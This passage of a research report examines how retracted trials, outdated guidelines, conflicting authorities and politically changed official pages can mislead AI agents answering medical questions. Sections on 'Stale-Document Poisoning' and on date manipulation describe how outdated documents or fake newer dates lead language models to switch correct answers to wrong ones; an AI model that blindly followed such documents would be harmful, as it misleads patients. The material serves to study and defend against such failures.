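where yᵢ is the result of trial i (for a risk ratio, its logarithm) and wᵢ is its weight. Taking out a retracted trial deletes its term from both sums. The pooled effect moves a lot if the trial carried much of the weight and disagreed with the rest, and hardly at all otherwise.

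The researchers were able to reproduce the published results of 3,902 meta-analyses to within about 0.01, then removed the retracted trials and reran each calculation. The median meta-analysis had one retracted trial, and the median share of retracted trials was one in six.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
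| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

These percentages are adjusted because many of the meta-analyses shared a trial or came from the same review. The unadjusted counts, 392 changes of direction and 692 of significance, come to 10% and 18%. Either way, about four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance. Similarly, Bakker and colleagues cite an earlier study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing retracted data made little difference to most results. But they also cite a case study of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in which one trial with fabricated data affected more than half of the analyses in 22 meta-analyses.

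Small meta-analyses were the most likely to change direction, with odds 2.63 times as high for those with 10 studies as for those with 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to side effects being rarer, which makes the estimates less stable, and to fewer trials reporting them. An agent therefore has the most reason to check the studies included in a review when the question is about a treatment's safety.

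If removing a retracted trial changes the result of a meta-analysis, that doesn't prove the published result was wrong. Removing a sound trial from a small meta-analysis would sometimes change the result too, and the study has no comparison group of sound trials to show how often. Its results suggest that this matters, because some trials were retracted for reasons other than bad data, such as plagiarism, and removing them changed the direction of the effect almost as often as removing trials with data problems (8.0% against 8.5%). These made up about three in ten of the retracted trials. Still, a conclusion that depends on a trial nobody should use has lost part of its support, whatever the reason for the retraction.

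### Droperidol and granisetron

Carlisle's 2006 Cochrane review is a serious example of this problem. One of its meta-analyses pooled 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron for preventing nausea after surgery. It found a risk ratio of 1.36 for nausea with droperidol (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.77). At that ratio, if 30 in every 100 patients felt sick after granisetron, about 41 in 100 would after droperidol. A doctor who read this would have good reason to prefer granisetron.

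Journals have since retracted 16 of the 19 trials. Xu and colleagues don't say in the example who ran the retracted trials, but most were probably Fujii's. The remaining three give a risk ratio of 0.94, or about 28 patients in 100. The interval is now 0.67 to 1.33, so droperidol could be a third better or a third worse. There is no longer evidence that granisetron works better, but three trials are too few to show that the drugs work equally well.

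Checking the trials for retractions when the review was written wouldn't have helped. The German doctors had published their suspicions six years before the review, but the retractions came six years after it. Reviews usually appear before the retractions. Only 324 of the 847 reviews (38.3%) appeared after the earliest retraction among their trials. Reviewers could have caught at least one bad trial in each of these with a routine check, but evidently didn't. The other 523 reviews appeared before any of their trials had been retracted.

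An agent reading such a review today can find retraction notices that didn't exist when the review was written, but it has to get the list of trials that the review pooled and look up each one. It needs to do this even for Cochrane reviews, which are among the most respected sources in medicine and which OpenEvidence now licenses, because about 17% of the affected meta-analyses came from them. Cochrane updates its reviews, but Xu and colleagues observed that after an update had dropped some retracted trials, journals sometimes retracted other trials in the same review.

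### From reviews into guidelines

Xu and colleagues next looked for clinical guidelines that had used the most distorted results. They counted a meta-analysis as substantially affected if removing the retracted trials reversed a significant effect, or changed both the direction and the significance. They found 218 such meta-analyses in 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents drew on those reviews. The documents include formal guidelines, consensus statements and committee opinions from the World Health Organization and other bodies. More than half came out after 2018.

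The 157 guidelines all used a distorted review, but they didn't necessarily give wrong advice. For example, a 2014 American guideline on nausea after surgery cites Carlisle's review, but Xu and colleagues report that the guideline didn't use the comparison of droperidol with granisetron. The study doesn't count how many recommendations would change.

The same guideline did rely on the review for safety. It described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as "well established", based partly on "valid meta-analyses". One of the review's meta-analyses had found that droperidol caused no more dizziness than a placebo, with a risk ratio of 1.01 from eight trials. All eight have been retracted, so that meta-analysis now contains no evidence. The general statement may well still be true, since it covers several drugs and much other data, but a reader who followed the citation to find out about dizziness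 would find nothing usable.

In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses the team considered, every trial was retracted. The team treats these as a special kind of change, and they could make up a large part of the 218 badly affected results. If so, a badly affected result has typically lost all its support, and fewer results have reversed. An agent should then say that the evidence is missing, not that the treatment doesn't work.

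A 2019 Canadian infertility guideline is harder to judge. It advises against offering letrozole alone to couples with unexplained infertility because it has no advantage over clomiphene, another drug that stimulates the ovaries. One of the reviews behind it pooled four trials that counted mature follicles, the sacs that release eggs. With all four, letrozole produced 0.40 fewer on average, with an interval from 1.68 fewer to 0.89 more. Without the one retracted trial, it produced 0.20 more, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.23. The result changed direction and became significant, so it counts as substantially affected. But 0.20 more follicles doesn't necessarily mean more pregnancies, so the recommendation could easily still be right.

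According to the study's summary, a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, and each review contaminates about three guidelines. Both averages cover only part of the sample. The first covers only the 312 trials that any review had pooled, and across all 1,330 retracted trials it would be about 0.6. The second covers only the 68 most distorted reviews. Dividing 157 documents by 68 gives 2.3 guidelines per review, though the average would be higher if some guidelines used several of the reviews.

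In other respects the study probably understates the problem. It covered only publications in English, and it didn't follow trials that guidelines had cited directly. It also included only randomised trials, so it would have missed the *Lancet*'s now-retracted case report on codeine and breastfeeding. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) features a look back at that report 20 years on.

### Telling the authors

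Avenell, Bolland and colleagues ran a randomised trial, reported in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, to test whether telling review and guideline authors about retractions leads them to publish corrections. They began with 27 retracted trials on osteoporosis and neurology, all from one research group, and found 88 reviews and guidelines that had cited them as evidence without acknowledging the retractions. Two researchers independently judged how removing the retracted trials would affect each publication. They expected the findings to change in 45 of the 88, and substantially in 39 of those.

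That is a much higher proportion than in the VITALITY study, but the two aren't directly comparable. Avenell and colleagues relied on researchers' judgement of whole publications, while Xu and colleagues recalculated individual meta-analyses. One group's trials on the same few treatments are also likely to appear in the same reviews, so removing them all takes out more of each review's evidence.

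In September and October 2020, the team sent up to three emails about each of the 86 publications, out of 88, that had not already been corrected. It randomly assigned whether the emails went to one author or up to three, and whether they included the journal's editor. The team got replies about 44 publications. Writing to up to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, but including the editor made no significant difference.

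A year later, only 9 of the 86 publications had been corrected. Corrections were no more likely for publications whose findings would probably change than for those whose findings would probably stand, and the choice of email recipients made no difference either. Because the team emailed someone about every publication, the trial can't show how many would have been corrected without the emails, but the emails can have prompted at most 9 corrections.

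Avenell and colleagues conclude that email alerts aren't enough, and propose marking reviews and guidelines that cite retracted work until their authors have dealt with the problem. Marking doesn't depend on the authors replying. It would also help an agent, which could find a warning on the review itself far more easily than a notice on one of the 19 trials inside it. Journals would need to put the warning in the title for it to reach the model reliably.

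## Official guidance that has gone out of date

A guideline can become a bad source even if journals never retract any of the trials behind it. New trials appear, or the issuing body changes its advice, and the old document stays online. An agent that reads a superseded guideline could in principle find its replacement, but if new evidence has made the guideline outdated and the body hasn't responded yet, there is no replacement to find.

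### How guidelines are made, dated and withdrawn

A professional society or public agency appoints a panel to write a guideline, and the panel decides which questions to answer. Researchers search the literature up to a certain date. The panel weighs the findings and agrees on recommendations, usually grading the strength of each. This takes time, so a guideline is already slightly old when it comes out. For example, Spain's national programme published a stroke guideline in 2009 based on a literature search that began in 2007.

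A guideline has at least three dates: when researchers searched for evidence, when the issuing body published the guideline, and when somebody last edited the web page. Search tools tend to show the publication date or the edit date. The search date best indicates which evidence the panel could have seen, but it usually appears only inside the document.

Many bodies that issue guidance set a review date in advance. *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* (Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues, 2001) pointed out that a fixed date can waste money when a field changes slowly and come too late when it changes quickly. Bodies also miss their review dates. *Finding a needle in a haystack*, a search for guidelines on the psychological care of cancer patients, rejected more guidelines because they had gone ten years without an update than for any other reason.

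A review doesn't always settle whether a whole document is out of date, because some recommendations may be invalid while others still hold. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* uses the example of a heart failure guideline with 37 recommendations to raise the question of how many would have to be invalid before the whole guideline needed updating.

Withdrawing a guideline rarely removes it from the web. The CDC keeps many old pages on an archive subdomain, which an allowlist entry for cdc.gov would normally cover. The European Society of Cardiology publishes its guidelines in a journal, which keeps every edition as part of the scientific record. Libraries also copy official sites. A 2002 page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which reported that seven of the agency's guidelines should be withdrawn, survives in a web archive at the University of North Texas. An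 agent that found one of those guidelines in an archive might not find the page reporting that it should be withdrawn.

A curated corpus can also go out of date, because it is a copy made on a particular day. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves from the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises the health service in England. Any system like this answers from the editions its builders loaded until they load new ones.

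### How long guidance lasts

The best-known estimate comes from *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle and colleagues, 2001), which assessed 17 guidelines that the agency had issued in the 1990s. The team surveyed 170 members of the original panels, 71% of whom replied, and searched for new evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid. The team couldn't reach a conclusion about the last one. AHRQ (2002) named the seven that warranted withdrawal, including those on depression, unstable angina and heart failure.

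From these results, the team estimated that half of guidelines are outdated after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6) and one in ten after 3.6 years (2.6 to 4.6). *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* traces the common advice to reassess guidelines every three years to the lower end of the second interval, 2.6 years. According to *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*, most handbooks adopted the three-year rule. The 17 guidelines behind these estimates, all from one American agency, are a small sample for such a widely adopted rule.

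Systematic reviews seem to last about as long as whole guidelines. Shojania and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2007) checked 100 reviews for new evidence important enough to justify an update. The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 23% needed updating within two years, and 7% already needed it when published.

An agent usually repeats a single recommendation, so how long that recommendation stays current matters more to the user than how long the whole document does. Researchers randomly sampled 113 recommendations from four of the Spanish programme's guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They went through 39,136 references from roughly the next four years, and two clinicians and a methodologist judged which studies could trigger an update. They found at least one such study for 25 of the recommendations (22%).

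It is tempting to estimate the risk at any age from the 5.8-year figure. If guidelines went out of date at a constant rate, the share outdated after *t* years would be

1 − 0.5^(t/5.8),

which at three years is 1 − 0.5^(3/5.8) ≈ 0.30, or 30%. The Spanish figures are lower:

| Years | Whole guidelines outdated, assuming a constant rate | Single recommendations needing an update, as measured in Spain |
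|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 8% |
| 2 | 21% | 14% |
| 3 | 30% | 19% |
| 4 | 38% | 22% |

A gap in this direction is expected, because a guideline contains many recommendations and can become outdated when any important one does. But 30% is probably too high for three years, because it assumes that guidelines go out of date at a constant rate. That rate implies that 35% are outdated after 3.6 years, whereas Shekelle and colleagues estimated 10%. Their guidelines went out of date slowly at first and then quickly.

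If the true figure for whole guidelines is under 10%, single recommendations appear to go out of date faster than the guidelines that contain them, probably because the two teams counted different things. The Spanish team searched exhaustively, counted a recommendation as outdated as soon as one new study might prompt an update, and measured time from the original literature search. The American team did a limited search and relied more on experts' judgement of whether a guideline needed changing.

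A recommendation can need an update without being wrong. New studies reversed only one of the 113 Spanish recommendations, which concerned drug treatment for depression. The assessors agreed poorly about which studies were important enough to count, so the 22% figure is rough.

Neuman and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2014) avoided this problem by looking at what the issuing bodies did. They traced 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines to the next edition. The new editions kept 80% of them, downgraded or reversed 9%, and left out 11%. They kept 90.5% of the recommendations based on several randomised trials and 73.7% of those based on expert opinion. An agent that can't find a newer edition could therefore use the evidence grade beside a recommendation as a rough guide to whether it still stands.

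Recent estimates of how long guidance lasts are shorter, at least for guidance under constant review. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 1,182 NICE recommendations on COVID-19 and found a median lifespan of 739 days, about two years. The pandemic was an extreme case because so much research came out so quickly.

The details of ordinary medical advice can also change quickly. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared copies of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, from December 2025 and September 2026. Its editors had revised 283 topics in the American edition, and a Gemini model judged that 140 of the revisions included a substantive clinical change. The researchers' corpus had 354 American topics, so a hospital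 still using the December copy in September would have had some outdated advice in about 40% of them, though most of the advice in each topic presumably stayed the same.

### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery strains the heart, so doctors hoped that starting the drugs beforehand would prevent heart attacks. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, a trial the team had stopped early because the drugs seemed to save so many lives. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, American safety organisations then promoted the treatment and made it a measure of hospital quality.

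The *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* cites three trials by other researchers, from 2005 and 2006, that didn't find the same benefit. The POISE trial followed in 2008 with 8,351 patients, far more than the earlier trials. Patients who took the beta-blocker metoprolol had fewer heart attacks but more strokes, and 3.1% of them died, compared with 2.3% of those who took a placebo.

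In 2009, Poldermans's team published another favourable trial, DECREASE IV, and the ESC issued its guideline. Cole and Francis, cardiologists at Imperial College London, wrote in the *BMJ* that the guideline recommended starting beta-blockers before surgery in patients with ischaemic heart disease or an abnormal stress test. Hawkes (2013) reported in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* that Poldermans chaired the committee that wrote the guideline. The committee considered POISE, but NEJM (2013) explained on its blog that when the committee combined all the data, the effect on deaths was neutral because the DECREASE trials offset the harm in POISE.

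In November 2011, Erasmus University's medical centre dismissed Poldermans for research misconduct. Wiki Journal Club lists the problems with the DECREASE trials as lack of proper consent, inappropriate data collection and fabricated data. Poldermans expressed regret but said his errors were unintentional. The ESC left its recommendation in place.

In July 2013 Sonia Bouri, Darrel Francis and colleagues at Imperial published a meta-analysis in *Heart* that left out the DECREASE trials. According to the NHS summary, the nine remaining trials had 10,529 patients. Starting beta-blockers before surgery raised the risk of death by 27%. MDedge reported the team's estimate that abandoning the guideline would prevent up to 10,000 deaths a year in the UK.

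If a treatment raises the death rate by 27%, it causes 0.27 ÷ 1.27, or about 21%, of the deaths among those who receive it. For beta-blockers to cause 10,000 deaths a year, about 47,000 treated patients would have to die each year. The estimate therefore depends on British doctors having followed the guideline closely, and nobody knows how many did. Francis told NEJM that there was no reliable way to work out the true damage.

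The 27% is uncertain too, because it only just reached statistical significance and came mostly from POISE. According to Medical Xpress (2014), editors of the *European Heart Journal*, which the ESC owns, objected that POISE had used very high doses immediately before surgery, which the guideline didn't recommend. That is a fair criticism of the estimate of deaths, but it does little to defend the recommendation, because much of the evidence for starting earlier and at lower doses came from the discredited trials.

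*Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a later overview, reports that the drugs prevent one heart attack for every 72 people treated, but cause one death for every 214 and one stroke for every 352. That is about 14 fewer heart attacks, five more deaths and three more strokes per 1,000 patients.

In August 2013 the ESC and its American counterparts announced that doctors should no longer start beta-blockers routinely and should decide case by case. In January 2014 Cole and Francis published an article in the *European Heart Journal* that put the possible toll across Europe at 800,000 deaths. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the journal withdrew it within 48 hours for further review. The ESC replaced the guideline in August 2014. The new edition said only that doctors "may" consider starting beta-blockers in some high-risk patients, and advised against starting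 with high doses.

The ESC did not publish a newer version of its 2009 guideline until August 2014, almost three years after Poldermans's dismissal. For most of that time, an agent restricted to the ESC's site would have found the 2009 guideline, checked that it was the latest edition, and recommended a treatment that may have been killing people. A version check would not have helped until the new edition came out.

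### What models do when advice has changed

A model can give superseded advice because it learned the old version in training. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a guideline. Each question offered the current advice, the old advice, two other plausible answers, and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time, the old advice 15%, and one of the other two wrong answers 3%. Most of its wrong answers had therefore once been right, which makes them hard for a user to notice.

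Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training data. If so, a model may favour old advice even when the new edition came out well before its cutoff.

Search had mixed results. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two different sets of research tools. Its accuracy on current advice rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set and fell to 76.6% with the other. In one failure they examined, the agent had found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents that conflicted with it.

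Bergamaschi and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models. They wrote 630 patient cases in which the right answer depended on the changes in BMJ Best Practice, and gave them to seven of Google's smaller Gemini models. Unaided, the models followed the new advice in 70.9% of answers on average. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and giving the models the updated topic added 15. When given the superseded topic, every model scored well below its unaided score. Gemini models also helped to write the cases and graded the answers, which may have affected the scores, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between the scores with the old text and the new.

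An outdated document can also make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise get right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice had been reversed. The study showed each model one outdated document per question, using only questions the model had answered correctly without it. On medical questions, a small Llama model changed to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a small Qwen model 37%. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

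This is a concern for anyone who uses an allowlist, because developers often give agents much the same instruction to rely on the approved sources and not on their own memory. The instruction is useful when the sources are current, and no correct answer in the test became wrong when the medical documents were up to date. Better models aren't necessarily safer. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the medical questions correctly on its own, but it changed 74 of 83 correct answers after reading an outdated document.

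Models can also make mistakes when they are given the new guideline. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the guideline that had replaced it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but it included everything that had changed in only 77.9%.

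Most of the incomplete answers didn't repeat the old advice. Qwen3-4B, a small model the team studied in detail, kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers but more often left something out, such as a condition on who should get the treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, 61 of which were also clinically wrong. Omissions can therefore matter, but most of the incomplete answers would have been safe to follow.

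### Whether dates and version labels help

Many search systems rank passages by how closely their meaning matches the question, which is a poor way to tell editions of a document apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a deadline from 30 days to 60. Both versions match a question about the deadline almost equally well. The paper cites VersionRAG, a system that records how documents replace one another. In a test about document versions, VersionRAG answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

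Putting a date on a document isn't enough to stop models from following it after it lapses. For 50 of their reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the old document twice. The prompt first gave a date when the advice was still in force, then a date after it had lapsed. Models should have followed the document only the first time. With only the dates, a large Qwen model switched in 6 of 50 cases and a large Llama model in 7. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases. Llama switched in 47 when this was stated in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table.

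The models could apparently follow a clear label but couldn't work out from the dates alone that the advice had lapsed. The labels helped the smaller models much less. Still, putting a notice such as "replaced in August 2014" at the top of a page, and in every passage a system takes from it, looks like an easy and effective fix, though an organization that hasn't admitted its advice is outdated won't add one.

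Telling a model to prefer new guidance helps a little. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share of clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the share that included the whole change stayed about the same.

Tests of these methods can also go out of date. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on current cancer guidelines. Its score on an older set of lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its score on liver cancer, where the guidance hadn't changed, rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the lung cancer answer key, which was largely outdated and penalised models for current answers. A developer who trusted that key could have concluded that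 the update had made the model worse.

### Why not just take the newest document?

Having the agent prefer the most recent document nearly always works for two editions of one guideline from the same body, but it works much less well as a general remedy, because a newer document can have weaker evidence behind it. In 2009 the newest major trial of beta-blockers before surgery was DECREASE IV. An agent that preferred it to POISE, from the year before, would have chosen a discredited trial over a sound and much larger one.

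Intensive care has had similar reversals. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* compared single-hospital trials in which a treatment had saved lives with later trials of the same treatment at several hospitals. Guidelines initially recommended or suggested seven of these treatments. They have since dropped two and still suggest the other five, although the larger trials found no clear effect on deaths. For the two that were dropped, an agent that had kept to the advice from before the recommendations would have been right.

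Most new evidence doesn't change the advice. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a project that monitored 20 cancer guidelines for a year and found 80 new pieces of evidence. Only 19 led to changes, in six of the guidelines, and the rest supported the existing recommendations. New editions also repeat much of the old ones. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that models sometimes followed guidelines published after the models were released, partly because the advice was already in an earlier edition. A rule that excludes everything over three years old would therefore discard a lot of good guidance.

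A publisher could also make models favor an old page by putting a new date on it. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), researchers added made-up dates to passages and changed nothing else, and all seven models ranked the passages with newer dates higher. When one Llama model had to choose the more relevant of two passages, the dates reversed more than a quarter of its choices. Models thus seem to give dates too much weight when they compare passages and too little when they judge whether one document still applies.

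Ahmed and colleagues tested a more careful approach, which ranked documents by relevance, date and signs that they had been replaced. Each search returned one current document and two outdated ones. With this method and accurate dates, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The method made little difference without dates, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

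Sometimes an old edition is the right one to read. A patient may want to know whether a doctor's decision in 2012 followed the guidance of the time, and a researcher may need to know what an earlier edition recommended. In Guan and colleagues' test, models' accuracy on questions about past guidance was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on questions about current guidance. Deleting old editions from a corpus would leave models with nothing to check when answering questions about the past. Keeping every edition, labelled with the dates when it applied, would help with questions about both past and current guidance.

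## When listed authorities disagree or reverse themselves

Labelling every edition with its dates helps an agent choose between two versions of one guideline. It doesn't help when two respected bodies, often both on the allowlist, have current guidelines that conflict.

Authorities disagree for several reasons. Their panels may rely on different trials, or accept the same trials but differ on how many side effects are worth one prevented heart attack. A panel that advises a tax-funded health service has different patients and a different budget from one that writes for American doctors. One panel may have searched the literature years before the other. Occasionally a government tells a panel what to recommend. Except in that last case, both sides can easily be reasonable, so an agent that assumes one is mistaken will often mislead the user.

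### A blood pressure of 134/84

A blood pressure reading gives the pressure in the arteries when the heart beats (systolic) and between beats (diastolic), in millimetres of mercury. Suppose a 58-year-old asks an agent about a clinic reading of 134/84, which later readings have confirmed.

The same blood pressure reading can count as hypertension under the US guideline but not under the European or NICE guidelines. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) defines stage 1 hypertension as 130–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic, unchanged since 2017. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) still starts hypertension at 140/90, but introduced an "elevated BP" category for readings of 120–139 over 70–89. The current NICE guideline also starts hypertension at 140/90 in the clinic, and requires confirmation by readings taken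 outside it.

The advice differs as well as the name:

| Guideline | Name for 134/84 | When it recommends drugs at this reading | Usual target on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 2025 | Stage 1 hypertension | Straight away for people at higher risk, and for others if lifestyle changes haven't worked after three to six months | Below 130/80 |
| European, 2024 | Elevated blood pressure | After three months of lifestyle changes, for people at high risk | Systolic 120–129 |
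| NICE, last amended 2026 | Raised, but not hypertension | It doesn't, because treatment for hypertension starts at 140/90 | Below 140/90 for people under 80 |

NICE recommends healthy-living advice for this person and another measurement within five years, or sooner if the doctor thinks it worthwhile. A patient whose treatment has lowered their blood pressure to 134/84 meets NICE's usual target but not the American or European ones.

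The American and European guidelines also define "higher risk" differently. *New hypertension guideline calls for earlier treatment and team-based care* (epocrates, 2025) gives the American cutoff as a 7.5% chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years, according to a calculator called PREVENT. The European cutoff is 10% on a different calculator. PREVENT counts heart failure and the main European calculator doesn't, so an agent can't compare a percentage from one calculator with the other guideline's cutoff.

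Part of the disagreement is about which trials to use. When NICE drafted its current thresholds in 2019, it said some studies central to other countries' guidelines had included people with conditions such as chronic kidney disease, which raise cardiovascular risk on their own. It decided it couldn't base its recommendations directly on those studies. The European panel put more weight on the steady rise in risk as blood pressure increases. In the European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC clinical practice guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure* (2024), the panel's chairs gave this as the reason for moving away from a simple division between normal and high blood pressure.

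Any fixed threshold produces odd results near it. Medical Brief carried a criticism of NICE's rule that compares a patient with a systolic pressure of 138 and a 20% ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with one who has a pressure of 142 and a 10% risk. Only the second qualifies for treatment. If we assume for illustration that drugs cut risk by a fifth, they would prevent 4 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patients like the first and 2 per 100 like the second. The criticism is a good one, but NICE has to consider what the health service can afford, and a lower blood pressure threshold would bring in many more patients. Even NICE's 2019 changes were controversial among British family doctors, and their trade magazine, Pulse Today, covered the extra work involved.

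Whether American and English advice differs also depends on the date. *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline-at-a-Glance* (Gulati, 2025) reports that the 2017 American guideline recommended drugs for low-risk patients only at 140/90 or above. So in 2024, a low-risk American with a reading of 134/84 would have got much the same advice about drugs as a low-risk patient in England.

### When to start breast screening

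Breast screening advice can differ widely depending on how health bodies weigh benefits and harms. England's health service invites women every three years from about 50 until they turn 71. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from 40 to 74. The American Cancer Society recommends yearly screening from 45, with the option to start at 40.

Earlier screening prevents some deaths, but it also causes more false alarms and finds some cancers that would never have done harm. An independent British panel estimated in 2012 that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from age 50 prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer and leads to treatment of 129 such cancers. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that is a good trade, especially for women in their forties, who have fewer cancers to find. Until 2024, the Task Force called screening in the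 forties an individual decision. It changed its advice because of rising cancer rates in that age group and computer modelling, without a major new trial. Even an agent that searches all three bodies' sites perfectly may not find a single correct age to start screening.

### The CDC's page on autism

A harder problem arises when an authority changes its position but its web address stays the same. Until 19 November 2025, the CDC's page on autism and vaccines said that studies had shown no link between them, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. That day the CDC replaced the text with a version that calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the ground that studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. The new version also suggests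 that health authorities ignored studies supporting a link, according to Patient Care Online (2025).

The new page kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk. CBS News reported that, according to a note at the bottom of the page, the heading remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy. According to KFF Health News, Cassidy had supported Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary after securing a promise that such statements would stay on the CDC's site. An agent that saw only the heading in a search excerpt could cite the page for a claim that its text contradicts.

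NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, defended the change by repeating the new wording. According to the Associated Press' *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don’t cause autism* (2025), the page cited no new research, and CDC scientists hadn't known about the change. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for American children's doctors, called the new text false, pointing to more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998 that covered over 5.6 million people in seven countries.

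HHS's argument sets a standard that no vaccine could meet, because no study can rule out every possible effect, however small. It is more useful to ask how large an effect the studies could have missed. Hviid and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found a hazard ratio for autism of 0.93 after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. The autism rate was slightly lower in vaccinated children, and the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 2%.

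HHS is right on the narrower point that researchers have studied MMR far more than some vaccines given earlier in infancy. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But a gap in research on one vaccine isn't evidence that it causes autism, and the gap has since narrowed. A 2025 study of 1.2 million Danish children found no increase in autism among those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient of several infant vaccines. The uneven research might justify a sentence on which vaccines researchers have studied most, but it doesn't justify telling parents that the whole question is open.

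OpenAI's sample list for semaglutide includes the CDC, so a hard filter using that list would have allowed the old CDC page on 18 November and the new one on 20 November.

### Three American vaccine schedules

The CDC also publishes a yearly schedule of recommended childhood vaccines. Before 2026, an expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), led the updates. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) reports that Kennedy removed all 17 members of the committee on 9 June 2025 and appointed new ones. The AAP began to diverge from the CDC that summer by recommending COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months.

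In December 2025, President Trump ordered a review of the U.S. childhood immunization schedule against those of "peer, developed countries". On 5 January 2026, the CDC's acting director approved a new schedule that federal officials had written without the usual committee process. The Congressional Research Service found no earlier case of a president directing changes to the schedule (*The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*, 2026).

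CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* describes the change as a cut from 17 recommended immunisations to 11. The new schedule didn't remove any vaccine, so the count is easy to misread. Influenza and rotavirus vaccines had been recommended for all children, but moved to "shared clinical decision-making", in which doctor and parents decide case by case. Hepatitis A vaccine and one type of meningitis vaccine were now recommended for high-risk children, with individual decisions for the rest. The vaccine for RSV, a respiratory virus, also moved to the high-risk category, but the same babies were still supposed to get it.

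HHS gave three reasons for the new schedule: other countries recommend fewer vaccines, public trust has fallen, and vaccine safety needs more study. The Congressional Research Service noted that HHS hadn't made clear how it chose the peer countries, and that the HHS assessment contained almost nothing about American health care and little about how common the diseases are in the United States. Comparisons between countries are also less informative than they seem, since Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had similar amounts of rotavirus disease before vaccination but made different decisions about the vaccine.

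Political direction is a reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't prove that every change was wrong. The new schedule also cut the human papillomavirus vaccine to a single dose. The World Health Organization had accepted a single dose as an option for girls and young women in 2022, and Britain adopted it for most teenagers in 2023.

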